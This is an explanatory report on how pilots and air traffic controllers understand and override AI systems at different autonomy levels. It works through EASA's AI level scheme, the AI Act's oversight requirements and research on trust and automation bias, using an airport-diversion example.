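# Explanation and Override for Pilots and Air Traffic Controllers at Different Levels of AI Autonomy

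## What an operator needs in order to supervise an automated system

Aviation has relied on automation for decades. Autopilots hold an aircraft's height and heading, and warning software alerts air traffic controllers when two aircraft are on course to come too close. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system that performs on its own a function a person used to perform. Newer systems, some built on machine learning, also recommend decisions, and a few carry them out. The operator (the pilot, controller or remote supervisor who works with the system) is still usually responsible for safety, and meets that responsibility mainly through explanation and override. An explanation is information about how the system reached its result. An override is any action the operator takes to stop, reverse or replace what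 the system has decided or is doing.

Diversions, in which a flight lands somewhere other than its planned destination, show how much override depends on explanation. Suppose a crew is flying from Sharm El Sheikh to Hamburg. About an hour before landing, they learn that a power outage has closed Hamburg. A tablet ranks the airports within reach and puts Hanover at the top. Hanover is the usual alternate for Hamburg, it has good ground connections for the passengers, and its weather is slightly better than Berlin's. The crew must accept or refuse the recommendation. But the ranking takes no account of traffic, and every other flight bound for Hamburg also needs somewhere to land. Hanover filled up when a power outage closed Hamburg in reality.

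*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) built the scenario from one pilot's experience and tested it with professional pilots in a simulator. The aid used a hand-tuned scoring formula rather than a learned model, but it weighed so many criteria that a user could hardly work out why one airport outranked another. The pilots knew that the software used only the information shown in its table. To reject Hanover for the right reason, they had to think of something missing from that table.

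### The work of crews and controllers

An airliner normally has two pilots. One flies, mostly through the autopilot and the flight management computer, while the other monitors and handles the radio. Both track fuel, weather and the state of the aircraft, and they keep a backup plan ready even on a quiet flight. When something goes wrong, many airlines have them work through a routine called FOR-DEC: facts, options, risks and benefits, then decision, execution and check. The dash marks a pause for reflection before the decision. A ready-made recommendation disrupts this routine because the crew sees an answer before reviewing the facts. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this pushes people to reason backward from the answer.

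The case for helping crews with diversions is still strong. Crews must gather information from several sources: weather from controllers, the briefing or the aircraft's own radar, technical faults from another display, and passenger handling over a satellite phone. The decision can take up to 20 minutes, according to Niermann, Küls and colleagues in *Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)*. At a cruising speed of 450 knots, the aircraft covers 150 nautical miles in that time, so an airport that was a good choice at the start may be out of reach by the end. The team's prototype, from the German Aerospace Center, shows the best three airports after scoring them on 16 categories of information, including traffic, which the Hanover ranking left out. It changes the category weights when the crew selects a mode, such as a medical emergency or the need to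 land as soon as possible.

An air traffic controller manages many aircraft at once, in a block of airspace or on and around a runway. The controller tracks their positions on a surveillance display, anticipates conflicts, and radios headings, altitudes and speeds to crews before passing each flight to the next controller. *AIRHILT* (2025), which presents a simulator for testing AI assistance, points to overwork, fatigue and lapses of attention as hazards for both pilots and controllers. A pilot can intervene by taking the controls, but a controller can correct an aircraft's path only by sending a new instruction and waiting for the crew to follow it.

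### Four functions and ten steps

The operator's remaining work depends on which parts of the task the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a designer can automate fully, partly or not at all: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In the diversion, collecting weather reports is acquisition, and working out that the crosswind is too strong for an aircraft with a failed engine is analysis. Ranking Hanover first is deciding, and flying the new route would be acting. A conventional autopilot does a great deal of acting and almost no deciding, while a diversion aid does nearly the reverse.

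An older scale has only one dimension. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) devised it for remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The table below follows the later, better-known version, and the right-hand column adds what each step leaves to the operator.

| Step | What the computer does | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Everything |
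| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Choose |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose, or look beyond the few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accept or refuse |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Withhold approval |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Veto before the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | Correct the result afterwards |
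| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request | Correct it, after thinking to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the operator | Correct it, if informed |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the operator | Nothing, short of switching it off |

If a crew is too busy to answer, a step 5 system does nothing, while a step 6 system goes ahead. This difference is easy to underrate because the operator can say no in both cases.

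Sheridan was later surprised at how seriously people took these levels. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex control rooms, agree with their critic David Kaber that models based on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. The four functions and the ten steps work best as a vocabulary for describing designs and are a weak basis for predicting performance. Regulators have since drawn up their own levels, such as those of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which begin with AI that enhances human capabilities.

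### Awareness, workload and trust, and how researchers measure them

A pilot needs situation awareness to catch the problem with Hanover. Mica Endsley's standard definition has three stages: perceiving what matters in the surroundings, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The pilot perceives that Hamburg has closed, comprehends that many flights have lost their destination, and projects that Hanover will be full by the time the flight arrives. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites Endsley's count of 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance.

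An operator may lose situation awareness without noticing at the time. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) describes a pilot whose mental picture drifts away from reality, and who keeps fitting new information into the wrong picture until some event makes that impossible. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reviews one rival to Endsley's theory that treats awareness as a continuing cycle between a person and the environment, and another that treats it as distributed across all the people and instruments in a system. Endsley's theory has the practical advantage of being easy to turn into questions with right answers.

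The best-known test of this kind is the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT). Researchers freeze a simulation at a random moment, blank the displays, ask the participant about the situation, and score the answers against what was actually happening. This is objective, but it interrupts the work and may test memory instead. The situation present assessment method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and records both answers and response times. It disturbs the task less, though a question can alert participants to something they had missed. With the situation awareness rating technique (SART), participants rate their own awareness afterwards. This is inexpensive, but people cannot report what they never knew they were missing. Researchers also use observers' ratings, task performance and eye tracking, which are all indirect measures. An expert can perform well with poor awareness,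 and people can look straight at something without taking it in. When two studies disagree about whether an aid improved awareness, they may have measured different things.

Workload is the mental demand of a task relative to the operator's capacity. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance. Some also measure physical signs such as pupil size. A single rating after a long session can hide a few minutes when the operator had no spare capacity, which may be when an override was necessary.

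Trust is harder to measure. A common definition, from Lee and See, treats it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts the measures into self-report, behaviour and physiological signals. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes several studies in which what people said about an aid did not match how they used it. Behaviour is also ambiguous, because two people can rely on an aid to the same extent while holding quite different opinions of it, as *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out.

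To supervise a system safely, an operator needs calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches the system's reliability. Overall acceptance rates are a poor measure of this. Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 recommendations, and two operators each accept 90 of them. One operator rejects the ten wrong recommendations, while the other rejects ten correct ones and accepts all the wrong ones. To distinguish between these operators, researchers have to count over-reliance (following the system when it is wrong) separately from under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right).

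Complacency and automation bias are two well-studied problems related to over-reliance. Complacency is insufficient checking of automation that seems to be working. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Researchers measure it by inserting failures and counting how many of them participants miss, or by tracking how often participants look at the underlying instruments. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of searching for information oneself. It leads people to overlook a problem because the aid gave no alert, or to act on advice that other evidence contradicts. Researchers test for it by planting an error, such as the recommendation of Hanover. This test needs a comparison group that doesn't receive the recommendation,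 because some pilots might choose Hanover unprompted.

The more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) call this the automation conundrum in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. In experiments on the degree of automation, operators' awareness also tends to fall as the machine does more.

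### Transparency and explanation

One response is to make the automation more transparent, which Van de Merwe and colleagues define as showing what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. (Some engineers instead call a system transparent when it is so unobtrusive that the user forgets it is there, as with a good remote-controlled arm.) A widely used model, which Gao and colleagues summarise, divides the information shown to the operator into goals and actions, reasoning, and projections, a division designed to match Endsley's three stages.

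The National Academies distinguish this kind of real-time display from explanation, which describes the logic and factors behind a past result. Both can include reasons, but they differ most in when the operator can use them. Operators don't have time for a long explanation when their workload is high. The committee believes that when time is short, people will decide mainly from the live display, while explanations will improve their understanding of the system for the next occasion. Some researchers argue that people under pressure will be too overloaded to evaluate an AI system at all, even with a live display, so their understanding has to come from training beforehand or debriefing afterwards.

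The German prototype has features of both kinds. Coloured rings on its map show at a glance how far apart the three best airports are. A pilot with time can also put a favourite airport in third place and see why it ranks lower. The designers want crews to do this in normal flight, long before an emergency. EASA's term "operational explainability" covers both needs and means the system's capacity to show the operator, in usable form and in time, how it reached a result.

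More explanation does not always help. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations increased trust, and with it the risk of over-reliance, even when they contained no meaningful new information. A crew that reads a fluent account of Hanover's runway and weather may be less likely to ask about the traffic there.

### Forms of override and the conditions for using them

A veto, such as rejecting Hanover as the airport, stops an action before it begins. It is the mildest form of override because the aircraft continues as before, although somebody now has to find another airport. Intervention comes later and changes what the system is doing while it keeps running, as when a pilot sets a new altitude on the autopilot. Disconnection switches off a function and immediately leaves its task to the operator. If the autopilot has been holding the wings level against an uneven load of ice,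 the aircraft may roll as soon as the pilot disconnects it. In a full takeover, the operator assumes everything the system was doing, including the decisions. Termination deliberately ends the flight, for instance by cutting the engine of an uncrewed aircraft over empty ground. It sacrifices the aircraft to protect people below, so it is not an option when there are passengers.

Some systems act too fast for an operator to veto their actions. The National Academies describe supervision "on the loop", in which the operator is not expected to step in before an error occurs but may still be able to switch the automation off or change how it behaves from then on. An operator in this role can limit the damage from an error but can't prevent the error itself.

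Any kind of override may be formally available but useless in practice. The operator needs permission from both the rules and the software. Some airliners, for example, limit how steeply the pilot can bank, whatever the pilot does with the stick. The operator also needs a physical means of overriding the system, such as a button within reach or, for a remote supervisor, a working data link. The operator then has to notice that something is wrong and understand it well enough to choose the right response. A pilot who senses trouble but misjudges its source may disconnect a system that is working correctly.

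The operator must notice the problem, understand it, decide and act early enough for the aircraft to respond before the safe options run out. The Hamburg crew has perhaps half an hour. If an engine fails just before the aircraft reaches the speed at which it can no longer safely abandon take-off, the crew has a second or two. There is a case for giving the machine full authority when no person could respond in time. Neerincx and colleagues describe how stress can also narrow attention, reduce the number of alternatives people consider and make them hold more firmly to their first choice. If the first choice on the screen is the machine's, a hurried operator may be especially unlikely to override it.

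The last condition is skill, because a takeover helps only if the operator can still do the job by hand. People get worse at tasks they rarely do, and Parasuraman and colleagues list skill degradation among the main criteria for judging automation, along with workload, situation awareness and complacency. An explanation can help an operator notice and understand a problem, but it takes time to read and cannot supply a missing control or restore lost flying skill.

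### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Laboratory experiments are the best way to isolate a cause, because researchers can randomly assign people to different versions of a system. They are much worse for estimating how large an effect would be in a cockpit. Zhang and colleagues observe that almost all the studies they reviewed of recommendation-based aids used simple, artificial tasks and lay participants. Jamieson and Skraaning want research to move toward the problems that designers of real operating environments face.

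Simulator studies with professionals come closer to real operations, but they have few participants. Zhang and colleagues recruited 32 pilots for four versions of their aid, about eight for each, and comparisons between groups that small can easily miss a real difference. Participants also expect something to happen, unlike a crew on its hundredth uneventful flight. Surveys and interviews reach more people and bring out practical objections that a designer would overlook, but they record what pilots and controllers believe they would do rather than what they do.

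Accident reports show how people acted under real pressure, often second by second. But a crew that noticed the fault and disconnected the system in time may leave no report, so accident reports cannot show how often overrides succeed. Service records can supply rates, but usually without a comparison group. Most of this evidence also comes from conventional automation with fixed rules. The National Academies expect people to have more trouble understanding systems that learn and change in use. A developer can freeze a learned model before it enters service so that it no longer changes, but the operator may still find its reasoning hard to follow.

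## How regulators grade AI by who holds authority

Before a developer starts work, a regulator has to decide how much evidence to require, and a program that ranks airports calls for a different amount than one that turns the aircraft toward an airport. EASA sorts such systems into six AI levels, from 1A to 3B. It set out these levels in 2024 in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance written ahead of binding rules.

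The levels build on the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and add a measure of authority. EASA defines authority as the ability of the operator or the system to make decisions without needing the other's approval. The first three columns of the table below follow EASA's scheme, and the last adds the form of override available at each level.

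| AI level | Function given to the system | Authority left to the operator | Kind of override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports acquiring and analysing information | Full | Disregarding the information |
| 1B, human assistance | Supports decision-making | Full | Refusing the suggestion |
| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Directed decisions, automatic action | Full | Veto, intervention or disconnection, at any point |
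| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decisions and action | Partial | Intervention in any action, sometimes after the system has decided |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decisions and action | Limited, upon alerting | Takeover or termination in selected cases, after an alert |
| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decisions and action | Not applicable | None |

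Four terms in the table describe how much control the operator has. In *directed* operation, the operator can monitor the system's tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. In *supervised* operation, the operator can still monitor the system and intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions with relative independence, and the two must maintain a shared awareness of the situation. In *safeguarded* operation, the operator oversees the operation as a whole and can override selected decisions when safety or security requires it and an alert has sounded. After that, the operator may regain partial or full authority, depending on the event and on how the developer planned the operation. In *non-supervised* operation, there is no operator to override the system.

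### One diversion at six levels

Suppose the crew from Sharm El Sheikh has just been told that Hamburg is closed, and a machine-learning model is helping with the diversion. At Level 1A, the model collects weather, runway and fuel data for every airport within reach. It may also sort and combine the data and use them to make predictions. A forecast that Hanover will have no parking left in 50 minutes would therefore still be Level 1A, although it is probably the most useful thing the crew could learn.

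The software reaches Level 1B when it helps the crew choose between options, for instance by ranking Hanover first. Two options are enough, as in EASA's example of a suggested radio frequency that the pilot either confirms or changes. The software may also leave some options out and remain at 1B. The aid that Zhang and colleagues tested works this way, but EASA's scheme would not grade it because it used a hand-tuned formula, and Issue 02 covers only systems with at least one machine-learning model. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a newer product that looks like a closer fit. FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, shares its name with the crews' decision routine. It organises information, points out uncertainty and compares options, which would put it at 1B. Kairós insists that the pilot remains the decision-maker.

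Developers have to propose a level and justify it, which can be difficult. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) presents a tool that drafts hazard scenarios for safety analysts from past incident reports. The paper places the tool at 1A because an expert reviews every output and the model makes no decisions. But the human also makes every decision at 1B, so this reasoning doesn't separate the two levels. An analyst who accepts or rejects each scenario arguably does much the same as a pilot who confirms or changes a frequency. EASA tells applicants in doubt to assume the higher level.

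At Level 2A, the system acts. This level covers software that reprograms the route and flies it after the crew picks Hanover. It also covers software that picks Hanover itself and starts the turn, as long as the crew can follow and reverse everything it does. EASA gives the example of an automatic landing in which the system decides to continue at the last decision point and the pilot can still break off and climb away.

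EASA does not clearly separate Level 1B from Level 2A. It says that at 1B only the operator carries out the chosen action, but a note adds that a Level 1 system may carry out actions automatically, depending on the planned operation, without affecting its level. Yet EASA assigns the automatic execution of an operator's own decision to 2A. A developer whose software enters the route after the crew has chosen Hanover could find support for either level and would have to use the rule about doubt.

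Level 2A covers steps 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A system that waits for the crew's approval before turning toward Hanover can have the same AI level as one that turns unless the crew vetoes the turn in time.

EASA illustrates Level 2B with a "virtual co-pilot" in an aircraft with a reduced crew. Unlike a 2A system, it takes over some decision-making authority, shares situation awareness with the pilot, and can reassign tasks during the flight. After Hamburg closes, it might ask the pilot to handle the radio while it compares fuel and runways. It might then choose Hanover and begin changing the route. EASA expects the two to talk in ordinary language, so the pilot could ask how many other flights are heading for Hanover.

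For Level 3A, suppose the aircraft carries only cargo and its supervisor sits on the ground. The system diverts to Hanover by itself, and the supervisor can override it only after an alert. If the model doesn't account for traffic, nothing prompts it to raise an alert about Hanover. The supervisor may learn of the problem only when the aircraft has been circling in a queue and is running low on fuel. Level 3A differs from Level 2 in that the operator steps in only when safety requires it, rather than at will. EASA's example is a person who supervises several drones and terminates the flight of one after an alert.

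At Level 3B no operator is watching, so any check on Hanover's capacity has to be built into the software before take-off. In Issue 02, EASA separated Level 3A from Level 3B only by whether an operator is present, and left the details for later guidance.

### Partial authority with full power to intervene

EASA calls the operator's ability to intervene in every decision or action a strong prerequisite for both Level 2A and Level 2B. Yet at 2B the operator has only partial authority, and it is not obvious how this is consistent with being able to intervene in every decision.

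This follows mostly from the definition of authority, which concerns who may decide without asking, rather than who can intervene to stop what is already happening. A virtual co-pilot that may choose to divert to Hanover unprompted has some authority, even if the pilot can cancel the diversion afterwards. The wording of the definitions fits this reading, since directed operation includes the operator's ability to cross-check every decision and supervised operation omits it. A pilot at 2B may learn of a decision only when the system acts on it.

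This is still an unusual use of the word. A captain lets the first officer decide many things unprompted and can overrule any of them, and nobody in aviation would call the captain's authority partial. EASA almost certainly doesn't mean that the pilot needs the system's approval for some decisions, though its definition, taken literally, could mean that. Nothing else in the description of Level 2 gives the system such a veto, and a veto would contradict the prerequisite.

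EASA's prerequisite also leaves a gap because it calls for intervention in every decision "and/or" action. A system could satisfy that wording if the pilot could stop its actions but not change the decisions behind them. If the pilot cancelled the turn toward Hanover, the system would keep Hanover as its destination and propose the turn again a minute later.

A pilot with a complete right to intervene may still do so too late. Suppose the virtual co-pilot has told air traffic control that the flight is going to Hanover, and other aircraft have meanwhile taken the remaining space at Berlin. The pilot can override the system and take back control of the aircraft, but can no longer choose Berlin.

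The European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations want humans to keep full control and accountability in all operations (ECA & IFALPA, 2025). As EASA uses the term, humans have full authority only up to level 2A. The associations could accept a level 2B virtual co-pilot if by full control they mean the right to stop anything the system does, but not if they mean the right to approve each decision beforehand.

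### Why the level stays fixed while modes change

A system's AI level reflects the most the system is able to do, and during development it helps determine which of EASA's objectives the developer has to meet. The level never changes in flight, even though a pilot may change the autopilot's mode many times and the automation may drop to a simpler mode by itself after a fault.

Suppose a diversion aid normally just ranks airports but can also fly to one and land if both pilots stop responding. The developer has to classify the whole system by the emergency function, even if no crew ever needs it. This rule makes sense for safety assurance, because the function has to work the first time. The rule also gives developers a reason to offer the ranking and the emergency landing as two separate systems.

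EASA warns against the opposite mistake of dividing a system into very small functions. For example, a diversion aid may automatically discard an outdated weather report, which looks like a decision and an action. The crew was never supposed to supervise that step, so the step shouldn't raise the aid to Level 2. Developers classify the broad task that the operator and the system perform together, and leave out anything that the human or conventional software does alone.

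The level is fixed, so a crew can't use it to work out who is doing what at a given moment. A system certified at 2B may be flying the diversion or only displaying the weather, and the pilot has to learn which from the cockpit displays. Eding Yi makes a related point about air taxis in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), where he argues that certifying an intelligent machine does not determine what authority it has when circumstances change in the air.

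### Limits on safety-critical uses

How much a developer has to prove depends on two scales, the AI level and criticality. Criticality is how bad the consequences of a failure could be. Aviation engineers assign airborne software and hardware a development assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Air traffic systems have similar scales.

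In Issue 02, EASA announced that it would not at first accept machine-learning components containing items at assurance level A or B, or at the corresponding top levels for air traffic software, because there was little operational experience with its guidance and no accepted way yet to meet some of the hardest objectives. It also ruled out lowering the assurance level of items inside a machine-learning component, which can be allowed in conventional designs with independent backups. EASA plans to revisit these limits as experience grows.

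The two scales can rank the same systems differently. A learned model that estimates airspeed for the pilot's display would be at 1A, but an undetected error could be disastrous, so the limit might exclude it. The limit would not exclude a 2B system that works with the crew to rearrange passengers' connections. A system that ranks airports falls between the two. A crew with time to check the ranking can catch a bad suggestion, but a developer cannot simply assume that the crew will, because automation bias makes people less likely to check carefully.

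Issue 02 also covered only models trained on fixed sets of data and frozen at the time of approval. It excluded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Its table listed Levels 3A and 3B, but its guidance stopped at Level 2.

### Proposed Issue 03 and oversight from a distance

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that draw conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge). It also addresses Level 3, which EASA describes as opening the way to operations where the operator is remote or absent.

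The other end of the scale is now Level 0. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) describes this as AI that acquires and analyses information with no direct interaction with an operator and no link to decision-making. A model that removes noise from weather radar data before other software uses them might qualify. Level 0 covers learned components that nobody interacts with, which had no obvious place in Issue 02.

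*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog guide to the foreword and introduction of the 239-page draft, describes boundaries between levels that depend on whether a person is directly involved, who makes the decision, and how much authority the AI has. In this account, Level 2 still combines an override at any moment with a gradual release of "partial authority", so the oddity in Issue 02 seems to remain. The blog places the largest jump between 2B, where the human is predominantly responsible, and Level 3, where the AI has full authority to decide and act.

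The same guide describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. In *remote oversight*, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In *delegated oversight*, an independent technical system replaces the human monitor. For the cargo flight to Hanover, remote oversight would work only if somebody had thought of a full airport as a reason for an alert. A separate monitoring system could catch the omission, but only if it had its own traffic data. If it used the same data as the system it monitors, it would approve Hanover too.

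Issue 03 also appears to loosen one of the earlier limits. According to the blog, a developer who shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and a dedicated EASA board would judge each case. An emergency landing function could then get credit for the accidents it prevents, whereas certification has traditionally been based only on what happens when a system fails.

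### From guidance to binding rules

The concept papers are not binding. Binding rules are to come from a separate rulemaking task, whose first step was Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. The notice covers assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2, as Unmanned Airspace reported, but not Level 3.

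Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses, according to Ryan. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to add the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA plans to amend regulations including those on aircrew, controller licensing, air traffic management and aerodromes. Until that work is complete, developers who build to a given AI level are following a draft.

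Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. In the Hamburg diversion, a "cancel" button next to Hanover would meet only part of this requirement, because the crew would also need some way to learn that the ranking ignores traffic.

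Article 14 applies to aviation indirectly. The Act exempts aviation products from most of its direct requirements. Article 108 instead amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including those on oversight, into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI systems that serve as safety components. Crews and manufacturers will therefore encounter Article 14 mainly through rules from EASA and the Commission.

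The European Commission said most of the AI Act's high-risk provisions would start to apply on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027. In November 2025 it proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates are a poor basis for planning. For most aviation systems, the relevant date is when the new aviation rules take effect, and EASA has not finished writing them.

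Delegated oversight will be hard to reconcile with Article 14. The article calls for oversight by "natural persons", meaning human beings, but delegated oversight relies on a monitoring program. According to the blog guide, EASA designed both remote and delegated oversight to satisfy the article. The duty to take the requirements "into account" may leave room for delegated oversight, especially if people choose the limits that the program enforces and review its record. Even so, this differs considerably from having a person who can stop the system.

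Some oversight can also happen outside the flight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) works through an example from air traffic control in which experienced controllers with technical training continually test the AI. They gather reports from colleagues in different sectors, look for recurring errors, and determine in which situations controllers should use the system. They work with logs, incident replays and tools for tracing causes. No single crew could see that the diversion aid keeps sending everyone to the same airport, but a team like this could notice it after two or three closures, though too late to help the first crew.

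EASA accepts that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask developers two questions that an AI level does not settle: whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, and who remains responsible when advanced automation decides.

### The American preference for tools over teammates

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024, but the roadmap does not define levels of authority like EASA's. An FAA (2024) presentation lists the roadmap's principles, including using existing regulation as much as possible and proceeding in small steps so that experience from each can inform the next.

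The FAA's principles also include avoiding personification. The agency wants developers to "treat AI as a tool, not a human" and to assign responsibility clearly. Halldale's *Sorry Siri Apologies Alexa You Cannot Be a Virtual Co Pilot* quotes its objection that giving virtual assistants human names can obscure who is responsible for what. The roadmap assigns responsibilities to people and requirements to systems. If a system fails to meet its requirements, the fault lies with "the system designer and AI developer, not the AI itself", according to a passage quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

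EASA's Level 2B, with its virtual co-pilot and two "members" sharing goals, is close to what the FAA advises against. Some of the disagreement is only about wording. American engineers could build the same software and call it a flight management function with a voice interface, and European law does not hold the software responsible for anything either.

But the words may affect how people behave. If the virtual co-pilot says "I've set us up for Hanover", a tired pilot may credit it with the general knowledge of a human colleague, who would have thought of the other flights. A pilot who regards it as a tool has more reason to ask what data it used. On the other hand, a system that reassigns tasks during a flight has to coordinate with the pilot, and designers who refuse to think of this as teamwork might neglect that coordination. The FAA's principle clarifies who is to blame for a poor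 design, but it is much less helpful for deciding what the pilot and the system should tell each other.

### Whether levels help anyone design a system

The dispute over levels is older than EASA's scheme. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the department give up its debate over levels of autonomy. The board thought levels drew attention to the machine and away from how people and machines work together, which mattered more. It also objected to the idea that a vehicle operates at one level for a whole mission, because a single aircraft performs many functions at once, people play a different part in each, and the mix changes from one phase to the next. EASA's fixed level has this weakness by design, since a system that ranks airports, flies the chosen route and talks to the crew gets one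 level for all three functions.

Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and Woods went further in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). They call it a myth that autonomy has a single dimension, that levels of autonomy provide a useful scientific basis for planning development, and that a machine can take a person's place in a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. With the Hanover ranking, the crew no longer has to compare airports from scratch, but it now has to judge the ranking, including what is missing from it, which may be harder.

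Matthew Johnson and colleagues turned the criticism into a method in *Coactive Design* (2014). They start from interdependence, meaning what each party needs from the other to do its part. The designer breaks the work into small tasks and asks who could do each one, who could help, and what would have to pass between them. The resulting requirements are that each party can observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it when necessary. For the Hamburg diversion, this would mean showing the crew that the ranking has no traffic data, letting them anticipate how it will change as fuel burns off, and giving them a way to exclude Hanover and get a new ranking. Level 1B allows all of these features but doesn't require them, since a bare list of airports is also compatible with it.

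David Kaber took up the dispute in *Issues in Human–Automation Interaction Modeling* (2018). He doubts models built on stages of information processing, but would rather see better models than no models. In *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018), a commentary on Kaber's article, Endsley defends levels more firmly. She argues that designers cannot avoid the choice that levels describe, because somebody has to decide which parts of a task the machine performs and which the person performs. She treats this as one of several design choices, along with when control passes between the two and how the interface keeps the person informed. Defenders and critics of levels also disagree about whether higher levels reliably reduce operators' awareness, which is an empirical question.

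The critics seem right that a level is a poor guide to design. A developer told to build a "1B diversion aid" would know almost nothing about what to put on the screen. Their arguments are weaker against using levels to sort applications, and EASA describes its scheme only as a consistent reference for all parts of aviation. The risk is that developers will treat the requirements attached to a level as a complete design brief.

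EASA has a partial safeguard against this that has little to do with the levels. Before classifying a system, the developer has to write a concept of operations describing who the operators are, how they and the system divide the tasks, and what happens in realistic scenarios, including some in which the system performs badly. EASA also expects the developer to involve representatives of the operators from planning to approval. This process is quite close to the analysis Johnson and colleagues recommend. A team that worked through the closure of a major airport with a few airline pilots would probably hear about the other flights early on, since the Hanover scenario came from a pilot.

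## What explanations the European guidance asks for at each level

Once a developer knows that traffic matters in the Hamburg diversion, somebody has to decide what the cockpit display should tell the crew about it, and when. Issue 02 covers this in its human factors chapter, which gives developers numbered objectives, most of them with an "anticipated" way of meeting them. EASA drew on existing cockpit design rules and on reasoning about how people might work with AI, so the objectives are design expectations rather than findings. Whether explanations built this way help operators has to be tested in experiments.

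### Different explanations for operators and engineers

EASA separates operational explainability from development and post-operations explainability. Operational explainability is for people who use the system in their work, such as crews, controllers, control room supervisors and maintenance engineers. Development and post-operations explainability makes the model itself understandable to specialists. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes the same division in Proposed Issue 03 and names engineers, certifiers and accident investigators as the specialists. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) lists three kinds because it treats development and post-operations explainability separately.

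An engineer might want to know how strongly each input affected the ranking across a thousand test diversions. An investigator would want a record of the data the system had when it put Hanover first. The crew just wants to know whether the ranking took account of all the other flights.

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, argues that crews need explanations in operational language they can follow. It describes a prototype for tower controllers, built on a neural network, that suggests the order in which aircraft should use a runway. If an arriving aircraft flies faster than expected, the software may move the arrival ahead of a departure. On request, it shows the controller that the gap for the take-off has become too small. The controller can check the gap on the surveillance display, though the explanation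 gives no information about the neural network.

EASA expects that operators will become less aware of the logic behind decisions as systems gain authority, and it wants explanations to make up for some of that loss. In its view, an explanation that reports a malfunction should reduce trust in the system.

### What changes from level to level

The table below condenses EASA's expectations for each AI level.

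| AI level | Expected change in how the operator works with the system | Purpose of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | None | Nothing new; existing design guidance applies |
| 1B | Medium | To support the operator's own decision |
| 2A | Medium | To give feedback on the system's decisions and actions, so that the operator can cooperate with it |
| 2B | High | To let the operator and the system negotiate and argue toward a common goal |
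| 3A | Very high | To give the operator enough information to override a decision when necessary |
| 3B | Not applicable | None during operation, because there is no operator |

EASA's example of a 1B system is an assistant that suggests the best diversion airport. The EUROCONTROL paper describes a diversion assistant called COMBI, which uses a learned model to find up to three airports in under a minute, a job that can take a crew 12 to 15 minutes. The crew can question the selection and still picks the airport, but the paper places COMBI at 2A/2B because the crew and the software negotiate to some degree. Its developers would therefore have to provide more than the explanation required for a 1B system.

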